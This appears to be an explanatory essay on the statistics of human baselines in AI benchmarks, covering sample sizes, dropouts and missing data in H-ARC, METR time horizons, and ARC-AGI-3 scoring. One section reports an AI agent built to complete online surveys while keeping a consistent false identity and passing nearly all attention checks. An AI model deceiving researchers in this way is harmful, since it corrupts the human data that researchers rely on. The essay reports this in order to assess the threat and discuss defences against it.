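A score of 15 out of 20 is consistent with a person who would get anywhere from just over half to nearly 90% of such questions right. The volunteers who scored 75% on 20 LongReasonArena questions could therefore have been more or less accurate than GPT-5, which scored 84.2%, even without the doubts about how they worked.

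The same arithmetic applies when many people answer one item. *StateSight* calls an item "human-easy" if at least 80% of participants solved it and "human-hard" if fewer than 70% did. With 30 participants, an easy item needs at least 24 correct answers and a hard one at most 20, so four different answers can move an item from one group to the other. The Wilson intervals for those two scores, 63% to 90% and 49% to 81%, overlap a great deal. These labels are useful for describing large groups of items, but an item near the boundary could easily have the wrong label.

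### When twenty people are enough

A small human study can still be useful. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, tested 25 models and 20 people on 522 questions about what an image or a short video implies but does not show. One question shows a long shelf of law journals and asks whether two more white books would fit. They would fit in the gaps already there. Elorian, one of the two companies behind the benchmark, reports in its announcement *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) that three leading models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash) had three tries each and got it wrong every time, answering that the books would not fit.

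The people scored 93.1%. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%.

The published leaderboard gives a 95% interval for every model but none for the people. The interval for GPT-6 Astra is ±4.1 points, which the researchers obtained by bootstrapping over tasks. They drew 522 tasks at random from the 522, allowing repeats, recalculated the score, and did this many times to see how much the score varied.

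We can put a rough interval on the human score. The breakdown by confidence is consistent with one answer per task, with 486 of 522 correct and about 26 tasks per person. If the answers were independent, the Wilson interval would be 91% to 95%. Since they came from only 20 people, it is safer to base the interval on the number of people. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, as assumed earlier, the interval is ±4.7 points.

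The gap is 39.5 points. The two errors are independent, so we combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives an interval of about ±6.2, or 33 to 46 points. Doubling the assumed standard deviation to 20 would widen the interval only to about 29 to 50, so twenty people are more than enough to establish which side is ahead.

The sample could still mislead if it was extremely unrepresentative. Guo and colleagues hired the solvers through a professional data-annotation provider, whose workers may be more attentive than most people. Under the self-selection model used earlier, if each standard deviation of ability doubled a person's chance of being in the sample, the population would score about 84%, still 30 points above GPT-6 Astra. The population would score as low as the model's 53.6% only if each standard deviation multiplied that chance by seven. The average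 solver would then be more able than about 97% of the population, which is hard to believe of workers hired at standard rates for questions that need no expertise.

The choice of tasks limits the result more seriously. Annotators wrote 3,466 tasks, and the benchmark kept only the 15% that reviewers approved unanimously in three independent rounds. Reviewers were likely to reject any question whose answer people disagreed about. This is a sensible way to avoid bad answer keys, but it also removes questions that people would often get wrong. The 93.1% is therefore a human score on questions chosen for human agreement, and adding more solvers would not change that.

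Other choices matter less here because the gap is so large. Claude Opus 5 graded the models' answers, and when Guo and colleagues tried a stricter AI judge, scores fell by 2.4 points on average. Letting GPT-6 Astra work as an agent with tools raised its score to 59.3% on a subset of 388 tasks. On SimpleBench, either change would have reversed the order of Claude Fable and the nine people.

The same 20 people are too few to settle smaller comparisons. They scored 94.1% on images and 91.9% on videos, but the standard error of that 2.2-point difference is at least 2.3 points, so the scores don't establish that people find videos harder, even though 23 of the 25 models also did worse on them. When people said they were unsure of an answer, they were still right 85.7% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that people keep this ability even when they lack confidence, but the figure is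 based on 63 answers and has a Wilson interval of 75% to 92%.

### Planning a sample from the gap that matters

It is best to choose the sample size before testing anyone, based on the smallest gap that would change a conclusion. On SimpleBench, a gap of 1.8 points is fewer than four questions out of 204. A gap of 10 points might change someone's view of the model, but if a gap of four questions would not, there is no reason to pay for a study that can detect it.

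The formula above then gives the number of people. The figures in this table are for 80% power and include a small addition because researchers must estimate the spread from the sample.

| Smallest gap that matters | People needed if scores have a standard deviation of 10 points | People needed if it is 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 199 | 787 |
| 5 points | 34 | 128 |
| 10 points | 10 | 34 |
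| 20 points | 5 | 10 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed. The last row makes a small study look more reliable than it is, because the formula assumes that scores roughly follow a normal curve, and one confused or careless person can badly distort an average of five.

Researchers usually estimate the spread of solvers' scores from a pilot study, but small pilots give poor estimates. If ten pilot solvers' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 7 to 18. The researchers might then need anywhere from 17 to 107 people to detect a 5-point gap. Planning for a standard deviation towards the upper end requires more people but makes an inconclusive result less likely.

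If the items are meant to represent a wider skill, researchers need enough items as well as enough people. If the total number of answers is fixed and everyone answers every item, the error is smallest when the people and the items contribute equally to it. In the example with 1,800 answers, that means about 24 people and 73 items, so the StateSight design of 30 people and 60 items would be close to ideal.

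If the claim is only about a fixed benchmark, it is much better to have many people answer a few items each. Suppose the benchmark has 200 items and the budget covers 1,800 answers. If nine people answer every item, the standard error for that set of items is 3.4 points. If 180 people answer ten items each, with nine answers per item, it falls to 1.1 points. The solvers' total working time is the same, but the researchers have to recruit and instruct 20 times as many people. Short sessions also give solvers less time to get tired.

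The cost of adding solvers is often modest when the questions are short. SimpleBench asked people to spend about three minutes on each question, so 25 questions take 75 minutes. At the $12 an hour that some Prolific studies pay, 240 people would cost $3,600 plus the platform's fees. Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle. The SimpleBench team keeps nearly all its questions secret to keep them out of training data, and each additional solver could copy them. With 240 people who chose to take part, the study would detect a 1.8-point gap, but self-selection could easily have moved the human score by more than that.

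Researchers who can test only nine people can make the result more useful by publishing each person's score and the number of questions it is based on. Wei, Paskov and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that comparisons between people and AI are meaningful only if human baselines become more rigorous and transparent, and they offer a checklist for reporting them. For SimpleBench, publishing the nine individual scores would have been enough to replace the assumed standard deviation with a measured one.

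## Solvers who quit, fail or use AI

Researchers plan a sample size on the assumption that the people they recruit will finish the test, make an effort and do the work themselves. Even in a large and careful study, people who quit early can make the human score uncertain by more than ten points. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) measured human performance on the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which a solver studies a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The public puzzles come in a training set of 400 and a harder evaluation set of 400. The researchers recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, 783 for the training set and 946 for the evaluation set.

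Each person received five random puzzles, and about ten people attempted each evaluation puzzle. Before starting, everyone had to solve a practice puzzle and pass a quiz on the instructions, with unlimited retakes. They then had three attempts at each puzzle, with no time limit per puzzle, and learned after each attempt only whether it was right. They earned $10, plus $1 if they had solved one randomly chosen puzzle and described their solution in at least one relevant sentence. The average evaluation session took 29 minutes, so the basic pay was about $21 an hour.

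Even at that rate, 242 of the 946 people on the evaluation set (26%) left some puzzles undone, compared with 90 of 783 (11%) on the training set. LeGris and colleagues gave the first 241 people on the training set ten puzzles each, then cut the number to five to discourage quitting. The evaluation group never had more than five and still quit more than twice as often, which suggests that people are more likely to quit when the puzzles are hard. If so, the missing answers would have been less accurate than the ones in the data.

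### Putting bounds on the missing answers

People solved 64.2% of the evaluation puzzles they attempted. To find out how much quitting could have affected that figure, LeGris and colleagues simulated the missing attempts. For someone who had done two puzzles out of five, they drew three more at random and recorded all three as failures. They did this for everyone who had quit, recalculated the average, and repeated the process 1,000 times. This gave a pessimistic estimate of 55.9%. Recording all the missing puzzles as solved gave an optimistic estimate of 68.9%.

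A hand calculation gives nearly the same answer. Quitters left 13.3% of the assigned evaluation puzzles undone. The average would be 0.867 × 64.2%, or 55.7%, if they had failed all of those puzzles, and 13.3 points higher, or 69.0%, if they had solved them all. The gap between these bounds equals the share of data that is missing, however many people take part.

LeGris and colleagues consider both extremes somewhat unrealistic, since people also leave because of technical trouble, boredom or lack of time. If the quitters had solved 40% of their missing puzzles, the average would be 61%. The bounds account only for the effect of quitting, not for who signed up.

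On the training set, people averaged 76.2%, with published bounds of 73.3% and 77.2%. The hand calculation gives a wider range here, from 70% to 78%, probably because the simulation added missing results only until each person had five puzzles. It therefore treated someone who stopped after six out of ten as having finished.

The human score on the evaluation set also depends on how many attempts count and whether one successful person is enough.

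| Attempts allowed | Average score | Bounds allowing for quitters | Puzzles solved by at least one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | 41.6% to 54.6% | 95.8% |
| 2 | 60.2% | 52.4% to 65.4% | 97.8% |
| 3 | 64.2% | 55.9% to 68.9% | 98.8% |

The best AI system in the 2024 comparison, an elaborate program built around GPT-4o, scored 42.0% with two attempts. That is 10 points below even the pessimistic human estimate for two attempts, so people were ahead regardless of how the quitters would have scored. If a system had scored 60%, whether people were ahead would have depended on the quitters' scores.

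An earlier study had put human accuracy at 83.8%, but it used only 40 puzzles, all from the training set. Accuracy was about 8 points lower across all 400 training puzzles, at 76.2%, and another 12 points lower on the harder evaluation set, at 64.2%. Comparing a model's evaluation score with the 83.8% would therefore have overstated human accuracy by almost 20 points.

Lack of effort could have moved the score further than quitting did. On the evaluation set, 16.7% of people solved none of the puzzles they attempted. Someone with a 64% chance of solving each puzzle would fail five in a row less than 1% of the time. Some of these people attempted fewer than five, and some were surely much weaker than average, but others may not have been trying. Excluding everyone who solved none would raise the average to about 77%, assuming they attempted as many puzzles as everyone else. But it would also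 exclude people who tried and found the puzzles too hard, whose failures belong in the average.

There is some direct evidence of carelessness. Among the first 340 people on the training set, about 8% of wrong second and third attempts repeated a grid that the person had already submitted and knew to be wrong. LeGris and colleagues then changed the website to block repeats, which made the later attempts more useful but removed a simple way to spot people who were only clicking through.

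### Task lengths based only on successes

Missing results cause a different error when researchers measure how long people take. METR rates AI agents by their time horizon, the length of task, in skilled people's working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, fitted this curve to each model's results:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)).

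In this formula, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability. Since σ(0) is 50%, the model has a 50% chance of success when t equals h. If every human time were twice as long, h would also double, even with the model's results unchanged.

Most of these times came from METR's contractors, who had about five years' professional experience on average and had mostly attended universities ranked in the world's top 100. METR's own staff timed the shortest tasks, which take seconds. On the main set of longer tasks, about 460 attempts produced 286 usable successes. METR discarded the rest and took the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is the square root of one times four, or two hours, while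 the ordinary average is two and a half. METR's researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable success.

Failures were common partly because the bonuses rewarded success and speed. A contractor who saw that a task was going slowly was unlikely to earn the speed bonus and had good reason to give up and try another. Attempts were also limited to eight hours, so a person who needed ten would count as a failure.

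To see how this affects a task's length, suppose four professionals would need 2, 4, 12 and 24 hours to finish it, but none may work for more than eight.

| How the failures count | Estimated length of the task |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 2.8 hours |
| Count each as exactly eight hours | 4.8 hours |
| Let everyone finish | 6.9 hours |

Leaving out human failures makes people look faster than they are, so the task appears less than half as long as it is. A model that succeeds at such tasks half the time would then get a time horizon of 2.8 hours instead of 6.9, which understates its ability.

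One of the paper's main authors defended the choice in a later note for METR, arguing that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. If a contractor misreads the instructions and submits the wrong file after an hour, that isn't evidence that the task takes longer than an hour. The author accepts that the measured lengths would increase under survival analysis, a statistical method common in medical trials, which would treat a failure after five hours as evidence that the task takes more than five. In its standard form, the method assumes that people do not quit because they can see how much work is left, but METR's bonuses gave them a reason to do so.

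Other features of METR's baselines make tasks look too long. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human times probably overstate how long an expert would take at work, because contractors lack the background that an employee has. Kwa and colleagues tested this on a small set of real problems from METR's own software, and contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The times describe a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer or a recent hire, and are a poor guide to how long an expert takes on familiar work.

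### How often the professionals succeeded

Kwa and colleagues used the same method to estimate the contractors' own time horizon and got only about 1.5 hours. This means the contractors failed about half the time on tasks that take a successful professional an hour and a half. METR considers the estimate too low because contractors could earn more by giving up, so their results don't show the longest tasks they could do.

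*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that comparing models with the human results, imperfect as they are, is a better guide to human-level performance than METR's fixed 50% success rate. METR applies that rate to models however long the task, but people also become less reliable as tasks get longer. Using the human comparison, the essay forecasts that models will reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027.

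People fail at long tasks, and a fair comparison should account for that. But the contractors' failure rate is a very uncertain measure of their ability. Suppose 30% of attempts at four-hour tasks succeed, and half of the failures come from people who would have succeeded if they had kept going. If better incentives kept them working, the success rate would be 65%, and the human time horizon would move from below four hours to above it.

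The human figure of 1.5 hours is also surprisingly low compared with METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model. That estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, and even the lower end of its 95% confidence interval (1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours) is above the human figure. Either the model was already more dependable on long software tasks than professionals with five years' experience, or many of the professionals had stopped trying. The data don't show which, because METR did not design the payments to measure persistence.

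### The November 2026 reanalysis

METR's calculation also treats each human time as exactly known, even when it comes from one or two people. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis without that assumption in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a forum post with published code. Including the uncertainty in human times widens the confidence intervals around models' time horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

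A systematic error would cause a larger shift, for example if the contractors as a group were unusually fast or slow. Professionals differ widely in how long they take on the same task. If METR's times were all too long or too short by the typical difference between two people, models' horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A reported horizon of ten hours could then be anything from about 4 to 23 hours. More attempts by the same kind of contractor would not reduce this error, just as recruiting more volunteers through the same advertisement does not remove self-selection.

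The speed of progress is much less sensitive. The doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. Multiplying every horizon by 2.3 raises the line without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so if horizons double every 3.6 months, the rate METR reported in November 2026, the error changes the date at which models reach a given horizon by little more than four months.

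The slope would change if the error were different for short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have caused such an error by giving harder tasks to stronger people, and the public data cannot rule this out. Suppose a model's measured horizon rises from one hour to eight in a year, or one doubling every four months. If the people who did the eight-hour tasks work twice as fast as those who did the one-hour tasks, the slower group would have needed 16 hours for the long tasks. The true rise would then be four doublings, or one every three months.

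This would hardly matter over the whole history of METR's measurements. Its tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, or more than 13 doublings, so one extra doubling would change the average rate by less than a tenth. The METR author who defended leaving out failures makes a similar point. But the same note reports a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that most of the longer tasks have no human baseline. If METR has consistently misjudged their length, it could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

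### Longer tasks and estimated times

The long tasks have since become more important. METR's January revision, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), increased the number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31, out of 228, but by May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks.

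Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the added tasks as "estimated to take humans far longer" than those in the original set. Kinniment and colleagues cover difficulty estimation and baselining together in one appendix, and the two are hard to separate for tasks of this length. Attempts that stop after eight hours can't show how long a 27-hour task takes, so either someone has to work on it for most of a week or an expert has to estimate how long a person would take.

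Such judgements can be far off. Barry, who has built a separate statistical model of METR's data, recalled hearing that where METR had both an estimate and measured times for a task, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured average. This is second-hand and concerns some of the older tasks. If the same rate holds for the new ones, a task estimated at 24 hours would have about a 40% chance of a measured average below 8 hours or above 72.

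Random mistakes of this kind partly cancel out over many tasks, and METR found that adding random noise to the human times barely affected its trend. A shared tendency to guess too high or too low would not cancel out. METR could measure that tendency by paying people to fully attempt a few of the estimated tasks, chosen at random, which would cost much less than a baseline for all of them.

### When the solver is a chatbot

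AI use is harder to notice than quitting or failing because it leaves no gap in the data. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise research abstracts. They recorded keystrokes to see who pasted text and trained a program to recognise machine-written summaries. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

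That study was small, covered a task for which chatbots were especially convenient, and is now mainly of historical interest. Later evidence shows that the habit spread to other platforms and kinds of question. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Zhang, Xu and Alvero asked people on Prolific whether they had used a language model to help them answer open-ended survey questions, and about a third said they had. The true share may be higher, since people may under-report something that many studies forbid.

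In those cases a person still read the questions, but Sean Westwood, a political scientist, showed in 2025 that an AI agent can complete online surveys by itself. The agent he built for *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* kept up a consistent false identity and passed 99.8% of about 6,000 attention checks. His experiment did not measure how many participants already use such agents.

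Paid studies give people a financial incentive to use AI agents. H-ARC paid a flat $10 for about half an hour of work. A person whose agent finished the session in five minutes would earn $120 an hour, and could run several accounts at once. The same problem affects experiments that measure how hard people work by paying them for each unit of a dull job, such as copying out strings of characters. Once an agent can do the copying, output no longer measures anyone's effort.

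AI use can push a human baseline up or down. If people get a share h of items right, their chatbot gets c right, and a fraction a of the answers come from the chatbot, the measured score is

(1 − a) × h + a × c.

Suppose people would score 60% unaided and a third of the answers come from a chatbot that scores 90%. The "human" score is then 70%. If the benchmark is testing that chatbot, its lead shrinks from 30 points to 20, but cannot disappear unless every answer comes from the chatbot. A weaker chatbot can reverse the ranking of people and the tested model. If the chatbot scores 30%, the human score drops to 50%, and a tested model that scores 55% appears to beat people when it is 5 points behind them.

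AI use probably had little effect on H-ARC's results, and it might even have lowered the human score. In 2024, a simple program that gave the puzzles to Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved only about 20% of a sample from the evaluation set, so a worker who relied on a chatbot would usually have failed. If the study were repeated now, workers who used today's models could raise the score instead.

METR banned AI tools on most of its longer tasks and discarded the attempts of contractors who used them. But close to half of the 14 longest tasks in its original set came from RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks with an eight-hour budget, and *WeirdML Time Horizons* points out that solvers there could use language models. It argues that such help shortens human times and so lowers models' horizons. However, METR fixed the length of the RE-Bench tasks at eight hours and set the pass mark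 at the average score of people who had worked for about that long. Help from AI would therefore have raised the pass mark instead of shortening the time, but this also makes models look weaker.

### Which defences still work

Attention checks were designed to catch people who don't read the question, but an AI agent reads every question. The checks can even increase the share of agents in the sample. If a study has 80 people and 20 agents, and 85% of the people and all the agents pass, the researchers will keep 68 people and 20 agents, raising the agents' share from 20% to 23%.

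Asking people not to use AI helps. A follow-up study by Veselovsky and colleagues, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), estimated that about 30% of workers used a language model when the instructions did not mention it. Asking them not to, together with obstacles such as disabling copy and paste, cut that figure by about half. The remaining use is still a large problem, and disabling paste does not stop an AI agent that controls the keyboard, because it can type its answers.

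A record of how each person reached an answer gives researchers more evidence. H-ARC's website stored every action, about 345,000 of them on the evaluation set, so researchers can replay a solver colouring cells and undoing mistakes. A correct grid filled in row by row after a long pause, with no corrections, would look suspicious, but it would not be proof, because some people plan the whole answer before touching the grid. H-ARC also asked for a written description of each solution. In 2024 this was a reasonable check of whether someone had understood the rule, but it is now the part of the task that a chatbot can do most easily.

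METR's screen and audio recordings are stronger evidence, since a reviewer can see a chatbot window or notice a finished program appear all at once. But they do not show a phone beside the keyboard, and they take a long time to check. The baselines in the 2025 paper came to 2,529 hours of work, and watching just a tenth of that would take a reviewer about six weeks full-time. Recording is therefore practical for a few dozen experts but much less practical for a thousand crowd workers.

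The surest way to prevent AI use is to supervise people in a test centre, which solves most of the problem for short puzzles. Constant supervision is hardly possible for a task that lasts several days, because a programmer can discuss the problem with a chatbot overnight. Where supervising everyone is too expensive, researchers could test a random part of the sample in person and the rest online. If the online group scored 10 points higher, AI use would be one likely explanation, although the people who agreed to travel may also differ from those tested online.

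None of these measures makes people try, and a supervised solver who is paid a flat fee can still guess and go home early. Researchers can best judge effort from several signs together, including response times, results on easy items and repeated wrong answers. They should choose the rule for excluding people before they see any scores, because otherwise they can raise or lower the human score by deciding afterwards who was careless.

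### Professionals who no longer work alone

Even a perfectly enforced ban on AI may no longer produce a fair professional baseline. Some programmers will refuse to work unaided, as METR found in its developer experiment. Those who agree will be working in a way they have given up, and they may be out of practice at details they normally leave to an agent. Their scores will partly reflect the inconvenience of working without AI.

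If programmers get slower at working without AI, a model's measured time horizon could rise even though the model has not improved. Suppose a task took a typical programmer ten hours in 2023 and takes the same person, out of practice and working without AI, 13 hours in 2026. METR would rate the task as 30% longer, and the horizon of any model tested on such tasks would rise by 30%. If the programmer could use an agent and finished in five hours, the horizon would instead fall by half. In this invented example, the choice between banning and allowing AI changes the horizon by a factor of 2.6, which is more than the largest shift in the reanalysis.

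The argument has less force outside professional work. People normally judge whether two more books will fit on a shelf, or work out the rule of a grid puzzle, without tools. An unaided score is still the right comparison for such tasks because the claim is about human reasoning. It can also be right for professionals if the aim is to keep a fixed scale of task difficulty. In that case, times recorded before people came to depend on AI are valuable, and researchers should avoid mixing them with newer ones without accounting for the change.

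If the question is whether a model can replace a professional, the more relevant comparison is with a professional working as usual, which now includes using AI. Such a baseline goes out of date quickly. In METR's pilot on a fixed research task, people worked about 1.8 times as fast when only the model changed. A time for "a programmer with AI" therefore means little unless the researchers state which AI the programmer used.

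## Test conditions and scoring rules that change the human score

Solvers who finish the test, make an effort and avoid AI can still get very different scores on the same items, depending on what the researchers let them see and how the results are counted. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of varying how long people saw an image and when they read the question about it. It used 960 questions, 96 from each of ten published benchmarks.

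The researchers reduced every question to two options, the right answer and one wrong one, so that guessing would earn 50% on all ten benchmarks. One hundred people from Prolific answered 240 questions each online, and 20 others did the same in person. The results given here are for the online group. In some trials the image appeared for 80 milliseconds, long enough to take in the general scene but usually too short for the eyes to move. In others, people looked for as long as they liked. The question came either only after the image or both before and after it. Each person saw all four combinations of viewing time and question timing, so differences between participants cannot explain the results.

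| Condition | Image shown for | Question first shown | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9% |
| Cued glimpse | 80 milliseconds | Before the image | 68.7% |
| Free viewing | As long as the person wants | After the image | 75.8% |
| Guided search | As long as the person wants | Before the image | 81.0% |

The gap between the lowest and highest scores was 14 points (95% confidence interval 12.5 to 15.6). It varied by benchmark, from 6.7 points on SugarCrepe to 24.4 on RealWorldQA. Reading the question first raised scores by 5.2 points when people had time to search the image, but by only 1.8 when they did not.

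With only two options, blind guesses are right half the time, so these differences in accuracy understate the differences in what people knew. If a person either knows the answer or guesses blindly, an accuracy of A means that they knew a fraction 2A − 1 of the answers. On that assumption, people knew 34% of the answers after a glimpse and 62% after a guided search, a gap of 28 percentage points.

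Kang and colleagues gave the same questions to 20 models. Thirteen beat the people who had glimpsed the image, but only six beat the people who had read the question first and taken their time. Whether the other seven of those 13 are better than people therefore depends on the viewing conditions, which few benchmark reports describe. The strongest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 93.5% and beat people under all four viewing conditions.

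Guided search most closely matches how most of these models work, since they receive the question and the image together. Kang and colleagues recommend it as the standard condition, but warn against treating the resulting score as a ceiling on human ability. Participants could not zoom in on the images, which were between 2.5 and 6.7 inches wide. With no time limit, they typically looked for only two or three seconds. They had 240 questions to answer and were paid $14 an hour, so they had little reason to study each image closely.

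The number of answer options also affects the score. Another 33 people answered 192 of the questions with the original options restored, usually about four. Their guided-search accuracy was 57.8%, versus 73.6% on the same questions with two options. Most of the drop seems to come from fewer lucky guesses. After allowing for guessing, people knew about 47% of the answers in the two-option version and 44% in the original. Comparing people's two-option score with a model's four-option score would favor people by about 16 points.

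### A published score that people could not reach

The new study's results differed most from an earlier baseline on V*, which requires finding small details in large images. The published human accuracy is 98.95%. In the new study, people scored 60.6% with guided search, and those who had only glimpsed the image scored 48.0%, no better than a coin toss. A model that scored 80% would be about 19 points above the guided-search baseline but about 19 points below the published one.

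Kang and colleagues suggest that people may be unable to make out small targets in large images on a fixed-size screen. On one V* question, 13 of the 14 models that read the image and question together answered correctly, while at most two of five people did in any condition. They want to add a condition with zoom to find out how much of the gap zooming removes.

They call the comparison approximate because the published score covers the whole benchmark in its original format, while theirs covers 96 two-option questions. The format change cannot explain the shortfall, since having fewer options should have raised the new score. They also point out that the original researchers only wanted to show that people could solve the questions. The published 98.95% is good evidence of that, but it does not measure what people see in a few seconds on an ordinary screen.

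The study included two other benchmarks with published human scores. On Winoground, guided search came within two points of the published 89.5%. On MMVP, it gave 82.5%, compared with a published 95.7%. The real gap on MMVP is probably larger because the published score counts a pair of questions as correct only when both answers are right. People who get 82.5% of single questions right would get about 68% of pairs right if their mistakes were independent.

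The study's online sample was limited to fluent English speakers in the US, and each question got only four to nine online answers per condition. That is enough for averages over 960 questions but not for conclusions about any single question.

### Unequal instructions and practice

People and models can also differ in how much preparation they get. Andrew Lampinen's 2022 paper *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* re-examined an earlier comparison of their grammar skills. The test used sentences with one clause inside another, such as "The actors that the boy near the lamps watches laugh", where "laugh" has to agree with "actors" and "watches" with "boy". In the earlier comparison, language models had handled such sentences less reliably than people.

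However, the people had received instructions and training before the test, while the models had received neither. When Lampinen gave large models a simple prompt, with much less content than the human training, the models did better than the people and could also handle more deeply nested sentences than the people had faced. When he reanalysed the human data, he found that people may have been no better than chance at the hardest sentences when they started.

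Those models are long out of date, but researchers could easily repeat the error. The first comparison was between trained people and unprepared models, and it treated the difference in scores as a difference in ability. One GLUE task had the opposite imbalance, because BERT had seen far more examples than the crowd workers. Researchers can give people and models the same instructions and examples, or test both without any, but they should say which they did.

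### The ARC-AGI-3 test centre

ARC Prize controlled these conditions unusually carefully when it measured human performance on ARC-AGI-3. The full benchmark has 135 games, all with unexplained rules and goals. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, members of the public came to a test centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. They received about $130 for attending and $5 for each game they solved. Nobody mentioned ARC Prize or AI to them, so the study probably attracted fewer AI enthusiasts than an open challenge would have.

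People and models got the same short prompt and list of available actions. Each person had only one attempt at each game. ARC Prize could be sure this was their first, but could not verify that for players of the public preview.

The announcement gives the number of participants as 458, while *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical paper, reports 486 unique participants who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Neither explains the difference. The paper reports that ARC Prize excluded sessions in which people rushed through games with little effort, so 458 may be the number left after 28 people were excluded. The two counts may also have been made at different times. The difference hardly affects the baseline, because each game's human score comes from roughly ten people.

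ARC Prize calls the group for each game a "small uncontrolled panel". The base pay works out to about $87 an hour, which probably attracted people who would ignore a typical crowdsourcing task.

The payment rule gave people a reason to give up on hard games. An average attempt took about nine minutes, and people solved 42% of the public games they tried, so a new game earned them an average of about 24 cents a minute in bonuses. Spending ten more minutes on a hard game paid better than moving on only if the player had nearly a 50% chance of solving it. The median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, although staff did not ask people to stop until 20 minutes had passed. Some of the people who failed would probably have solved the game if they had kept going.

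The definition of an attempt has the opposite effect. An attempt had to include more than 30 actions, so people who gave up almost immediately did not count as failures.

### How 42% becomes 100%

ARC Prize reports that people can solve 100% of the games. Its published results for the 25 public games show 145 solves in 342 plays, or 42%. One game accounts for 54 of the plays, but giving every game equal weight raises the figure only to 45%. Only six of the 25 games were solved by more than half of their players.

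Both percentages are correct. A game counts as human-solvable if at least two people independently complete every level. All ten players solved the game r11l and only two of 14 solved bp35, but both games count fully towards the 100%.

With ten players, this standard is easy to meet. If each player has an independent 42% chance of solving the game, the chance that nobody solves it is 0.58¹⁰, or 0.4%, and the chance that exactly one person does is 10 × 0.42 × 0.58⁹, or 3.1%. At least two people therefore succeed about 96% of the time. Even a game that only one person in five can solve is more likely than not to pass.

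| Share of people who can solve the game | Chance that at least two of ten solve it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 26% |
| 20% | 62% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 42% | 96% |

ARC Prize also sent games that failed the test back to their developers, who revised or dropped them. This guaranteed a human score of 100% for the remaining games. That score shows that the benchmark contains no impossible games, but it would still be 100% if the average success rate were 25%.

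The 42% success rate counts only people who completed every level, and many of the others came close. In bp35, the ten players who got furthest all completed at least six of the nine levels. On the other hand, ARC Prize made the public games easier than the private ones it uses to score models, so the success rate on the private games is probably lower.

The human scores for the first version of ARC-AGI varied just as much. Two people who tried its private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, although *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on the second version, acknowledges that the private set had no official human baseline. Crowd workers tested by LeGris and colleagues averaged 64.2% on the public evaluation puzzles. The two sets of puzzles were different, but a model that scored 80% could have been described as well above or well below people, depending on which human score was used.

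### Scoring a model against first-time players

Models face a different scoring rule, which depends on how many actions they need. An action is a move that affects the game, so a model can think for as long as it likes at no cost. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the rule for each level that the model completes:

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²),

where h is the human baseline number of actions and a is the model's. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A level that it doesn't complete scores zero. (The equation in the technical paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text agrees with the 115% limit.)

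A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. It cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a game with six levels the weights add up to 21, so a model that completes only the first three levels can score at most 6/21, or 29%. The overall result is the average across games.

The squaring and the weights explain why early results were so low. A model that finished only the first of six levels, using four times as many actions as the baseline, would score (1/4)² × 1/21, or 0.3%. The best model at launch in March 2026 scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

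At that point, h was the second-lowest number of actions among the people who played the game. ARC Prize soon changed h to what it calls the upper median, which is the middle action count among players who completed the level, or the higher of the two middle counts if the number of players is even. If five players completed a level in 40, 50, 60, 90 and 150 actions, the old baseline would be 50 and the new one 60, so a model that took 120 actions would score 25% instead of 17%.

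ARC Prize made this change because one unlucky choice could largely determine the score when the baseline was as demanding as the second-best player's. In at least one level, a player who made the wrong choice early on could no longer reach the minimum number of actions, however well they played afterwards.

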